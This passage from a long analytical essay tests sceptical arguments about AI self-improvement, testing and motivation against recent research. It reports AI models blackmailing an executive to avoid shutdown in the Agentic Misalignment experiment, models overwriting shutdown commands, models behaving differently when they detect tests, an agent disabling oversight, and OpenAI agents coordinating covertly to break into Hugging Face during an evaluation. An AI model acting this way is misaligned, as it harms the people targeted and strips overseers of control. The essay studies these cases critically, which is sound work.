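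This partly supports Bentley, because even a model with access to its own weights needed marked problems to improve. In all these cases the marks came from an automatic source: the rules of Go, a computer running a program, or a list of correct answers. That suggests a narrower limit than the one he proposed. AI can improve without a human examiner where a machine can check success, but it has more trouble where success is a matter of judgement. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey by Wen (2026), supports this view. Wen found that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing further ones, but that no study has yet established reliable acceleration. He names the quality of feedback as one of the central constraints.

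### How much AI research AI now does

An intelligence explosion would depend on AI's ability to do AI research. Most of the evidence about this ability comes from AI companies. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports one of the best-known figures, which concerns Anthropic's Claude models. The share of code a model writes is a weak measure of its research ability, because an engineer can decide what to build and have the model write the code.

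In September 2026 Anthropic published an index meant to measure AI's role in its AI research and development, including work other than coding. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without any human in the loop. At AL3 the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. Anthropic rated 26 per cent of the work at AL4 in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, and none at AL5. The company compiled the index from internal messages and documents and used its own models to make the ratings. It plans to bring in outside evaluators, according to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, but until they report, readers have to rely on Anthropic's own figure.

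OpenAI followed with its own figures on 18 November. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports the company's estimate that its agents succeeded at 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. OpenAI warned that part of the increase may reflect which tasks its researchers chose to delegate. Working on their own, agents handled 79 per cent of assignments to monitor a training run, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

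The same report includes an unusual attempt to find out who had the ideas behind OpenAI's models. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, researchers on the first and largest stage of training credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released the same day as the report, some of them described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant. One said his main idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers on the later stages of training still credited people with all the ideas they named.

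In a small internal survey, 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to working with a mid-career human engineer and a model from 2024. This comparison closely resembles OpenAI's threshold for "High" capability in AI self-improvement. The blogger therandomarchivist writes in *2027* that OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra that rating.

Outside researchers have found a much sharper distinction between engineering and research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power for experiments. The original authors then graded the results as if reviewing for the conference.

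The agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers were clear rejections, with overall scores of two and one out of six. The agents had proposed much the same directions as the human authors, but they tested them on tiny or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and made no fundamental changes of direction afterward. They also requested dozens of reviews from other AI systems and never received an acceptance. They usually responded to criticism by adding a caveat to the text. They finished with hours to spare and more than half of the model budget unspent.

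One would expect this pattern if AI improves fastest at work that a machine can score. Kirgis and colleagues list several contests in which agents have beaten expert humans, such as making a small language model train faster, and in each the agent could see its score. An agent gets no such score when it has to decide whether a research question has a convincing answer yet. Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The team repeated one trial with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures, but both companies have since released stronger models.

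The newest evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research and published its findings in November 2026. Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare* reports that, on METR's estimate, Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, which would mean that in every twelve months AI assistance adds eight to nine months' worth of progress at the old pace. It was confident that larger training runs had not caused the acceleration, and it found no conclusive sign of a major obstacle in the coming year. It also judged that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the main stages of training entirely on its own.

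There are good reasons to be careful with the 80 per cent figure. METR itself called it very uncertain. Salvaggio adds that Anthropic commissioned the study, removed the most useful evidence from the published version, and was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. He also asks what the "self" in self-improvement refers to. At present it is a company, with its staff, computers and models, and calling this an AI that improves itself leaves out many of the people doing the work.

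### When a feedback loop sustains itself

AI could double the pace of research once, with no further acceleration, and this would not be an intelligence explosion. An explosion requires each improvement to make the next one come sooner, by enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding good ideas.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out how strong the feedback would have to be. They use elasticities. If a 1 per cent rise in one quantity raises another by 2 per cent, the elasticity is 2. In their model the strength of the loop is the product of three elasticities:

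- **Return to research:** how much the efficiency of AI algorithms improves when research effort increases.
- **Help from AI:** how much effective research effort increases when AI becomes more capable.
- **Return to efficiency:** how much more capable AI becomes when its algorithms become more efficient.

If the product is greater than one, progress keeps accelerating even when nobody adds researchers or computer chips. If it is less than one, progress slows down unless somebody adds them.

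The economists measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. They cite estimates that doubling the efficiency of the algorithms adds about 4.5 points. They calculate that the acceleration would sustain itself if each point raised research productivity by at least 15 per cent. This is about right, because 15 per cent a point compounds to nearly a doubling of research productivity over 4.5 points. If doubling research effort in turn doubles efficiency, each round of improvement leads to another of about the same size.

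They estimate the actual figure at about 9 per cent. Research productivity then rises by only about half over the same 4.5 points, and the strength of the loop is roughly 0.6. A 10 per cent gain in efficiency leads to a further 6 per cent, then 3.6 per cent and so on, so the total approaches 25 per cent, which is useful but far from explosive growth.

The 9 per cent figure deserves little weight because it depends on how much engineers think AI helps them, which people judge badly. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had made them 19 per cent slower. Cunningham and colleagues also think the figure has been rising, and they made their estimate before METR reported on Anthropic. They do not rule out that the loop will soon pass the threshold.

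Bottlenecks could weaken it again. By one estimate they cite, OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research and development computing power in 2024 for experiments rather than final training runs. An AI that has ideas a hundred times faster than a person would still have to wait for chips to test them. Human judgement could be another bottleneck, and the trials by Kirgis and colleagues suggest that for now it is. AI might also become much better at improving algorithms without improving nearly as much at anything else.

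Bentley's claim of "no singularities" has held so far, but not because of the first law. Companies and machines both supply the pressure he thought necessary. Whether it leads to an explosion depends on quantities that nobody has measured well. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop from a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that it may be difficult to detect an extreme scenario or to rule one out in advance. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90 of its code* reports that Anthropic considers a stall unlikely and believes it is on a middle path, where AI does far more of the work and people still choose the direction.

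### Ten to the power of a hundred tests

Bentley introduced his third law in reply to people who expect AI to grow with the speed of computers. He argued that computing power may double every eighteen months, but the amount of testing also grows exponentially, which slows progress. In his view, any small change to an intelligent system could destroy abilities it already has, so engineers have to test everything again after each change.

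His example is an AI that sorts objects into two classes by colour. If it distinguishes ten colours, there are ten cases to test. If it also uses ten shades, there are 100. Each further feature with ten possible values multiplies the number by ten, so 100 features give 10¹⁰⁰ cases, compared with about 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. He asks the reader to imagine that the AI is driving a car and the two classes are "road" and "obstacle".

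The arithmetic is correct, but the same argument would rule out AI that already works. A black-and-white picture of only 20 by 20 pixels can take 2⁴⁰⁰ forms, which is more than 10¹²⁰. Nobody has tested a number-plate reader on all the pictures it could receive, yet Bentley counts number-plate readers among the real AI that works. He also says that evolution tested brains in every possible situation, but no animal meets more than a minute fraction of the situations it could face, so natural selection works with samples, as engineers do.

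Suppose an AI makes a mistake in a fraction *p* of cases, and a tester draws *n* cases at random from those the AI will meet in use. The probability that the AI passes all *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the error rate were 1 per cent, the probability of passing 300 tests would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or just under 5 per cent. If the AI passes all 300, the tester can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 1 per cent. The number of possible cases does not appear in the formula, so the result is the same for a thousand cases and for 10¹⁰⁰.

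| Error rate to rule out, with 95% confidence | Random tests needed, all without an error |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| One in a million | about 3 million |

The number of tests needed depends on how reliable the AI has to be. Making the AI more intelligent does not by itself increase that number, although it may make each test longer and more expensive.

Even if Bentley were right that the testing needed for each new feature grows exponentially, the practical limits he expected would not quite follow, because computing power can grow exponentially too. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold each year. If every new feature required ten times as much testing as the last, computing power growing at that rate would still allow steady progress, with a new feature about every two years.

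### Where the worry about testing survives

A one per cent error rate is acceptable in a program that suggests films but far too high in one that controls a power station. To show that the rate is below one in a million, a tester needs three million trials without a mistake. If engineers fix a mistake found during testing, the tester must start the count again, because the fixed program is, strictly speaking, a different system. Bentley himself made this point about AI that keeps learning after it passes a test, comparing it to a human pilot who must renew a licence.

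Sampling also works only if the tests resemble later use. Passing 10,000 random tests in Arizona is little evidence of how a car will handle snow. The problem is worse for a general-purpose AI model, a single trained model that people can use for many different tasks, because users keep finding new uses for it and nobody can draw a random sample from uses that don't exist yet.

A more unusual problem is that the system may detect that it is being tested. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and reduced the pollution in the exhaust while they ran. Engineers wrote that software deliberately, but language models can learn to tell tests from ordinary use without anyone intending it. In 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote that it was probably being tested. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, 300 successes in tests are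 weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use, and more trials of the same kind would not help.

Testers can also run out of difficult questions. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that its model Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research because it could not easily do the job of a junior researcher at the company. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that the model had already reached the top of most of the relevant tests. The company's judgement therefore rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff, which is well short of 300 random trials and further still from exhaustive testing.

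Bentley's claim that testing takes more of an AI developer's time than anything else was better supported. According to The Next Web, reviewing code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic now that Claude writes so much of it. This is an instance of Amdahl's law, which limits the gain from speeding up one part of a process. If writing code takes half of a project's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the project still takes 55 per cent as long as before. Huxiu's Chinese overview *递归自我改进* ("Recursive self-improvement", 2026) cites a study in which checking the results accounted for between 74.8 and 93.6 per cent of the cost of self-improvement loops.

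*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes the effects of such testing in a mathematical model. Each new system must be evaluated, trained and deployed before it can speed up research, which causes a delay, and part of the potential gain may be lost along the way. Testing therefore does slow self-improvement, but how much depends on how long the checks take and how much of the gain gets through them, not on the number of conceivable cases.

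Companies are already automating some of the checking. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. One automatic monitor examined every action before an agent carried it out, and blocked about one in 47,000. Another flagged roughly 100,000 records a week for further automatic review, and people looked at about 50 of them. This removes much of the human bottleneck, but it also makes control depend on whether the monitors select the right 50 records for people to review.

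### Success half the time

METR's time horizons show how far AI models' ability has outpaced their reliability. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a given success rate. The usually quoted figures are for a 50 per cent success rate. The Decoder gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 for Claude Mythos Preview, with a doubling roughly every four months. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR described Mythos Preview as "at the upper end" of what it could measure without new tasks.

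Horizons are much shorter at higher success rates. METR originally estimated in August 2025 that GPT-5's horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes at 50 per cent and about 25 minutes at 80 per cent, a ratio of more than five to one. The 80 per cent horizon is also growing quickly, and the UK's AI Security Institute estimated in May 2026 that it was doubling every 4.2 months. At that rate, it would take about ten months to reach the current 50 per cent horizon.

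An 80 per cent success rate is still a low standard. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested a simple model in which an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task. In that model, an agent with a 50 per cent horizon of 16 hours has a 99 per cent horizon of only about 14 minutes. The real gap may be wider, because the model implies that the 50 per cent horizon is about three times as long as the 80 per cent horizon, and GPT-5's was more than five times as long.

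Bentley's third law applies quite well to systems that must not fail, such as cars, but self-improvement can make progress with systems that often fail. A researcher can let an agent try 20 ways of speeding up a training run, measure the results and keep the one that works, so an agent that fails half the time can still be very useful.

### Slower releases

Bentley himself used the driverless car as an example, noting that Google had driven its test vehicles 2,777,585 kilometres by June 2016 and was still testing. The same year, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in *Driving to Safety* that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles, or about 443 million kilometres, without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that they caused no more deaths per mile than human drivers in the United States. Google had covered less than one per cent of that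 distance.

Google began its self-driving car project in 2009, and the project's successor, Waymo, opened a service without human drivers to the general public in the Phoenix area in October 2020. The company launched before completing the full 275 million miles, starting in one city with wide roads and good weather and expanding as it gathered experience. In July 2025 it reported 100 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Testing delayed the product for years, as Bentley would have expected, but the amount needed was finite and much of it took place after the release.

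With language models, testing has sometimes stopped a release. Reuters reported in September 2026, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. This counts in favour of both Bentley and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, whom Bentley quotes as finding it hard to see why anyone would install such systems on a large scale without a lot of testing.

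But the tests came after OpenAI had built the model. By 18 November the company had released the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, so the public waited a few weeks longer for a more capable system. Safety problems have occasionally slowed development too. Axios reported that OpenAI said in August 2026 it had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks after its agents broke into the company Hugging Face during a security evaluation.

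An intelligence explosion would not need a public release. A company can use a model for research, under whatever precautions it chooses, as soon as the model works well enough for its own staff. The 27 OpenAI researchers said they preferred to work with the latest internal model.

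## The claim that fear of AI projects human motives onto machines

An AI could do harm even if its makers never released it. Häggström's second question is whether a superintelligent AI would be inclined to. Sceptics often reply that people who fear such a machine are really imagining a human tyrant. Bentley expected people to breed AI to suit them, as they have bred dogs. Pinker argued that the will to dominate comes from evolution rather than intelligence. He also argued that no sensible engineer would build a machine with a destructive goal. Each of these arguments could be right or wrong independently of the others.

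### Crops, livestock and pets

Bentley made a version of this claim at the end of his first law, in his volume with colleagues. He suspected that people fear a murderous AI because they have watched humans, who are very violent. He saw no reason to expect human violence from AI, since it does not have human intelligence. He thought AI would almost certainly evolve alongside people, who would shape it to their needs as they have shaped crops, livestock and pets. He pointed out that cats and dogs are not planning to kill all humans, and argued that a more advanced AI would fit so closely into human life that it would no more want to kill people than to kill itself.

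The comparison with breeding has some merit, because training adjusts a model towards behaviour that earns reward, and companies drop versions that customers dislike. But breeders don't always get what they want. People who selected pugs for flat faces also got dogs that struggle to breathe. Humans also domesticated animals less intelligent than themselves, and could pen up or kill the ones that misbehaved. In the same volume, Häggström compares people living alongside a superintelligence to chimpanzees, whose fate now depends more on human decisions than on their own.

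There is also a problem inside Bentley's essay. According to his first law, a system becomes more intelligent only if its future depends on its success. This is a kind of natural selection, and natural selection is where, in Pinker's account, humans got their urge to dominate. An AI that grew up under Bentley's conditions might acquire a tendency to protect its own future without inheriting anything from humans. (The parallel is loose, since a developer decides what counts as success, while evolution rewarded only descendants.)

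### Intelligence without ambition

Pinker's first argument in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019) is that people who fear a clever machine will enslave its makers confuse intelligence with motivation. He defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and says it does not supply the goal: "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." Humans combine reasoning with a taste for beating rivals and hoarding resources, he argues, because natural selection is a competition. He had already complained in 2014 that AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence", a line that Häggström quotes as an early example of Pinker's mistakes.

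The argument is right as far as it goes, though, and Bostrom would agree with it. His orthogonality thesis holds, roughly, that almost any final goal, meaning one an agent pursues for its own sake, can go with any level of intelligence. In a paper that predates his book, he imagined an AI whose only aim is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines, and another that calculates the digits of pi for ever. He thought it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal like these than one with human values.

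Pinker and Bostrom draw different conclusions from the same premise. Both conclusions follow, but only Pinker's is reassuring. He concludes that a superintelligence need not want power, while Bostrom concludes that it need not care about people.

At the Brussels workshop, Pinker suggested that a superintelligence could just as well have female traits such as compassion and motherhood, in which case everything would be all right. This departed from his own premise, because a machine without an evolved wish to dominate would also lack evolved kindness. Häggström thought the suggestion barely more relevant than asking whether the next planet astronomers discover will be male or female.

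### "Don't build such stupid systems!"

Pinker's second argument was that engineers need not build dangerous machines. At the workshop he imagined a machine whose makers had given it the goal of survival. He said it would do anything to survive, even destroy humanity, but that the remedy was simple: "don't build such stupid systems!" He later said much the same about a machine with the single goal of making paperclips, which he thought no one would ever implement.

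The 2019 essay extends this argument, claiming that stories about AI accidents refute themselves. In one story, an AI told to maintain the water level behind a dam floods a town to do so. In another, an AI told to make people happy puts them all on a drip of pleasure drugs. Pinker thinks such stories require people brilliant enough to design an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control of the world without testing it, and an AI that can rewire brains but cannot work out what its makers meant. He considers the abilities to balance conflicting goals and grasp a speaker's intentions part of intelligence itself.

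This is hard to reconcile with Pinker's first argument. If goals are separate from intelligence, a machine could be superb at pursuing a goal that humans find idiotic. He can rule that out only by defining "intelligence" to include good sense about goals. It is also possible to understand very well what people want without caring about it, as a successful fraudster does with his victims.

### Why a paperclip machine would resist shutdown

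Before Pinker made his remark, Häggström had addressed self-preservation in his own talk. He had sketched a theory by Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro about instrumental goals, which an agent pursues because they help it reach another goal. Under this theory, a machine can try to preserve itself without anyone programming it to. Häggström wrote afterwards that he was annoyed to hear Pinker ask who would be so stupid as to program self-preservation into a machine.

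Häggström's essay in the 2018 collection uses Bostrom's paperclip example to explain why. An AI runs a paperclip factory with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. Its engineers keep improving it, and one day, more or less by accident, it becomes able to improve itself. It quickly becomes superintelligent but keeps the same goal. It then turns the planet, including the people, into paperclips and continues into space.

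Simple arithmetic shows why such a machine would resist being switched off. Suppose it makes 1,000 paperclips a day and could run for 100 days, but the engineers intend to switch it off after ten. The shutdown would prevent 90,000 paperclips from being made. If trying to stop the shutdown would use up half a day's production, or 500 paperclips, and had even a one in a hundred chance of working, the expected gain would be 900 paperclips, so the machine would do better by trying. This calculation doesn't depend on fear of death or any feeling about the engineers.

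Paperclips could stand for almost anything the machine might produce, which is why Omohundro and Bostrom expect machines with very different final goals to share some instrumental ones. Besides survival, Häggström lists acquiring hardware and other resources, improving one's own software, and protecting one's final goal. He adds that a machine whose final goal conflicts with human values also has reason to hide that goal until humans can no longer resist.

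An AI's tendency to protect its final goal answers the common objection that such an intelligent machine would realize that making paperclips is silly. Häggström imagines the AI considering whether to switch to conserving ecosystems. It would compare the two goals by the only standard it has, the number of paperclips each would produce, and so would keep its original goal.

The example is meant to show that a catastrophe does not require a villain. He stressed that it is a deliberate caricature and that, as far as he knew, nobody fears literal paperclips.

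### What the argument assumes about goals

The arithmetic works only if the machine plans ahead, understands that someone can switch it off, and has some chance of preventing that. Its goal must also depend on what happens after the shutdown. If it had to make 5,000 paperclips by the fifth day and nothing later counted, a shutdown on the tenth would not affect its goal. A goal that gave enough weight to obeying the engineers would reverse the result.

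Pinker later offered two counterexamples. His iPhone does nothing to stop him dropping it into a toilet, and a bee dies when it stings to defend its colony. Neither does much to weaken Omohundro and Bostrom's theory that survival is useful for most goals. The phone does not plan, and the bee's death serves the goal Pinker ascribes to it, the colony's survival. The theory also allows for exceptions, since it covers only most goals.

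Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon raise a deeper philosophical objection, that the case for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. On their account, a machine needs general intelligence to outsmart humanity, and in humans this includes the ability to reconsider one's goals. But the machine would stay fixed on making paperclips only if its intelligence were purely instrumental, a skill at finding means. Häggström (2021) rejected the charge in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* and judged the standard argument "very much alive and kicking". The paperclip example suggests why, since the AI can reconsider its goal but has no reason to prefer another one.

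In the 2018 collection, Häggström wrote that the theory lacks the certainty of a mathematical theorem and may need revision. The same year, he looked for weaknesses in it from four directions in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (Häggström, 2018). Humans are an obvious difficulty for the theory, because they are the only generally intelligent beings anyone has studied and they do not have tidy final goals. They change their minds about what matters, and most of them do not try to acquire unlimited resources. AI's goals may be equally untidy, which would make it less predictable than a paperclip maximiser but not obviously safer.

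### Pinker and Russell

The best later exchange is a June 2020 podcast, *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations, Benefits, and Possible Existential Threat of AI* (Future of Life Institute, 2020). Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, accused Pinker of attacking a series of straw men. He said that he knew of no serious thinker on the subject who believed the danger was a will to dominate, and that the paperclip story was a thought experiment, not a forecast.

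Pinker answered that the stories all involve a machine with one goal, whereas even a car has brakes, a steering wheel and a silencer as well as an engine. Russell called this a red herring, because a system with many goals still needs a way to trade them off, and together they amount to a single ranking of possible futures. He said the trouble comes from whatever the designers leave out, and if they put a thousand terms in the formula, there would probably be another million they had not thought of. For example, no list of human values mentions the colour of the sky, yet many people would be very upset if someone changed it.

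An omission of this kind can make a system much worse. Suppose an AI directs a city's traffic and its designers score it on journey times, fuel and accidents, but forget noise. Noise then counts for nothing, so the AI would send any number of lorries past bedroom windows at night to save one second. Russell argued that a powerful optimiser will typically push whatever its objective omits to extreme values, because doing so lets it score better on what the objective includes.

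Russell also answered the claim that only someone extremely stupid would give a powerful system the wrong objective and deploy it worldwide. He recalled that LeCun, who worked for Facebook, had made this claim in an online argument with him. When Russell asked about maximising clicks, LeCun replied that Facebook had stopped doing that years ago. Russell asked why, and LeCun said it had been the wrong objective.

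Russell had said that the world is too complicated for anyone to foresee everything a system might do. In his best reply, Pinker argued that this complexity would also limit a superintelligence, which could not predict people's chaotic reactions and would have to learn about the world through experiments, no faster than events happen. This is a good reason to doubt stories in which an AI's plans work flawlessly the first time. It is a weaker reason to dismiss the risk from powerful systems that make mistakes, and Pinker himself expected "various forms of error and stupidity".

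Pinker and Russell ended up closer than their reputations suggest. Pinker conceded that he had perhaps "overestimated the common sense of the AI community". Russell did not think it particularly plausible that a superintelligence would destroy humanity, because he expected early warnings, followed by either strict limits or a solution. But he thought that finding the solution would require discussing how things could go wrong.

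### Blackmail at a fictional company

In June 2025 researchers at Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025), an experiment that seemed to provide data on what had been a thought experiment. They gave 16 models from several developers access to the email of an invented company. Each model acted as an agent, an AI system that uses software tools to pursue a task over many steps. In the main version, its instructions included the harmless-sounding goal of promoting American industrial competitiveness. The emails showed that the company was changing direction, and that an executive planned to shut the model down at five that afternoon and was having an affair.

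The researchers ran the scenario 100 times with each model and counted how often it tried to blackmail the executive:

| Model | Share of runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% |

Some models resorted to blackmail although nobody had told them to protect themselves. This contradicts Pinker's remark that a machine would fight for survival only if its makers were foolish enough to make survival its goal. When the researchers removed both the conflict over the goal and the threat of replacement, 15 of the 16 models never blackmailed anyone, and the other did so once. The models also understood what people would think of their behaviour, and some wrote that blackmail was unethical before sending the threat.

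Another version of the experiment fits the theory of instrumental goals less well. The researchers told the models that the replacement would have the same goal, and many still resorted to blackmail. A paperclip maximiser should have no reason to resist being replaced by an equally good paperclip maximiser, so these models were not simply calculating how best to serve their goal.

Language models that threaten, lie or try to survive may be imitating people, because they learn from an enormous amount of human writing that includes plenty of all three. In his first argument, Pinker assumes that a machine's motives come only from its designers, so any resemblance to human ambition is imagined by the observer. That assumption is no longer safe for a model trained on millions of stories about humans. Such a model may act like an ambitious person without having anything like that person's feelings.

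### What researchers learned from a chimpanzee

The experiment has serious limits, many of which Lynch and colleagues acknowledged. They deliberately removed less harmful options, leaving the models with little choice except blackmail or failure. The scenario was also contrived, with the incriminating email placed near the news of the shutdown. The researchers said they had seen no such behaviour in real use.

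Researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether its situation was real before acting. It blackmailed an executive in 55.1 per cent of the runs where it concluded that it was in real use, and in 6.5 per cent of those where it concluded that it was in a test. The researchers did not assign these beliefs at random, so whatever led the model to conclude that the situation was real may also have made blackmail more likely. The gap therefore doesn't establish that artificial tests make models look better than they are, or show how the model would behave in an actual office.

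*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) made the broadest case against this kind of research. It compares the search for "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that conflict with what humans intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and delighted her trainers by signing "water bird" when she saw a swan. The psychologist Herbert Terrace hoped for similar results from his own chimpanzee, Nim, but when he reviewed recordings of the sessions, he found that the trainers had been unconsciously cueing Nim. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs begging for an orange. He had apparently learned that signing a lot brought food, which explains his signing better than grammar does.

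The researchers who raised the apes relied on anecdotes, wanted a particular result and had not said in advance what would count against it. Summerfield and colleagues see similar habits in research on AI scheming. In one well-known experiment, a model tried to disable its oversight after its instructions told it to achieve its goal "at all costs" and that nothing else mattered. One could call this scheming, but one could also say the model was following its instructions.

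They also warn against taking a model's written reasoning for its thoughts. When researchers slipped hints about the right answer into exam questions, models often followed the hint but mentioned it in only 20 to 30 per cent of cases. The written steps may be an incomplete account of how the model reached its answer, which is at least as likely as the attempt to hide something that some readers saw.

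At least one apparent case of self-preservation in AI models has turned out to have a more mundane explanation. In 2025 researchers reported that models working through maths problems sometimes overwrote a command to shut down. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind examined this behaviour in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* and found that the instructions did not make clear whether finishing the problems or shutting down came first. When they stated that the shutdown took priority, the models they tested stopped resisting.

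In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry argues that the trouble starts with the vocabulary. In biology, he points out, deception means sending false information to aid one's own survival or reproduction. By that definition a language model, which doesn't reproduce, may be unable to deceive anyone. But a person who loses money because of a model's false statement is harmed even if the statement did nothing for the model's survival or reproduction.

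The critique works well against claims about what models *want*. It works less well against the figures from *Agentic Misalignment*, which come from repeated runs with a control condition, two of the things that Summerfield and colleagues ask for. They work at the UK government's AI Security Institute and call for better methods "precisely because we think these risks should be taken seriously". They also think scheming is possible in theory, partly because agents already set themselves intermediate goals. For example, a coding agent may decide to download software that nobody mentioned because it needs it for the task, which is also an instrumental goal, though usually a welcome one.

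### The attack on Hugging Face

A year later, between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of their hacking ability broke into a real company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

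METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on 26 August 2026. About 1,200 agents were supposed to be working in isolation, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised shared board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

METR also looked for a motive and found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. Information about the scoring would help them pass. METR did not report hatred of humans, a plan to seize power or a struggle for survival as the main motive.

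This is close to what Häggström had described, with a high score in place of paperclips. It also gives Bentley's comparison with breeding an unwelcome twist. If training rewards a system for scoring well, one might expect it to take a strong interest in how people keep score. (METR's finding does not establish that training caused the behaviour, although it fits.)

Sceptics can also fairly point out that OpenAI had set the agents a hacking test, so the incident is poor evidence about what an agent would do when given an ordinary task, such as planning a holiday. Around 500 of the agents did not join in. And if written reasoning is an unreliable guide to what drives a model, METR's account of the motive is uncertain too.

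The complaint about contrived settings has less force here, however, because Hugging Face was not part of the test. Nobody at OpenAI had built an agent to attack Hugging Face, but the agents broke in, whether or not they had motives in any human sense. The incident also poses a problem for Pinker's second argument, which relied on engineers to test a system before giving it any power, because the harm occurred during a test.

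Pinker could reply that the aftermath supports him. In the 2019 essay he credits feedback from accident statistics with helping to cut deaths at work, at home and on the road by more than 95 per cent since the early twentieth century. OpenAI's decision to pause part of its training after the attack looks like the same process, and Russell might call the attack one of his early warnings. But this process works only if an accident leaves someone able to learn from it. Whether it is enough depends on how bad the first serious failure is, which can't be inferred from primate psychology or engineers' good sense.

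Pinker's warning against imagining hatred or ambition in a machine holds up well. Häggström and Russell accept it, and the critique by Summerfield and colleagues strengthens it. But it doesn't follow that there is no danger. That conclusion assumes that only a malicious or ambitious machine would do harm, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face apparently needed neither malice nor ambition. The size of the danger remains uncertain, because the theory of instrumental goals describes a consistent long-term planner, while today's models are erratic, and a break-in at one company falls far short of human extinction.

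## The claim that forecasts are hype and laws should address present uses

Legislators have to decide how much attention to give a danger whose size nobody knows. Bentley advised them to give it none, and he supported this with a history of AI as a cycle of excitement and collapse. His conclusion, in the volume by Bentley and colleagues, goes through these steps:

1. Forecasts about AI almost always turn out completely wrong, even when leading experts make them.
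2. Bold claims attract publicity, which brings heavy investment and new regulation.
3. AI then fails to live up to the claims.
4. Investors leave, and the regulation stifles innovation.
5. Research sinks into an "AI winter", a period when "AI" is a dirty word and progress stops.

He therefore told lawmakers to leave scare stories to the cinema and to write safety rules and certification for each safety-critical use of AI. He warned that distraction by alarmism could lead to deaths. Giménez Barbat gave the same advice more briefly in the foreword, where she warned against legislating on problems that do not exist.

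Others made similar arguments. An article on the South African news site TechCentral warned that hysteria about AI could lead to stifling regulation and hasten another AI winter. *It's Going to Kill Us! And Other Myths* (2016), from the Washington think tank ITIF, urged policymakers to speed up AI rather than give in to fear. But sceptics about superintelligence did not agree on which present harms deserved a law. ITIF's five "myths" include the ideas that AI will destroy privacy and enable bias, whereas Bentley wanted rules to stop AI news services from polarising the public.

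### Shannon's robot

Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory, told American television viewers in 1961 that within ten or fifteen years laboratories would produce something not far from the robot of science fiction. Bentley remarked that forty years after that deadline, engineers could barely make a robot walk. (This was a little unfair to the robots. Four months before his essay appeared, Boston Dynamics had released a video of its humanoid Atlas doing a backflip.)

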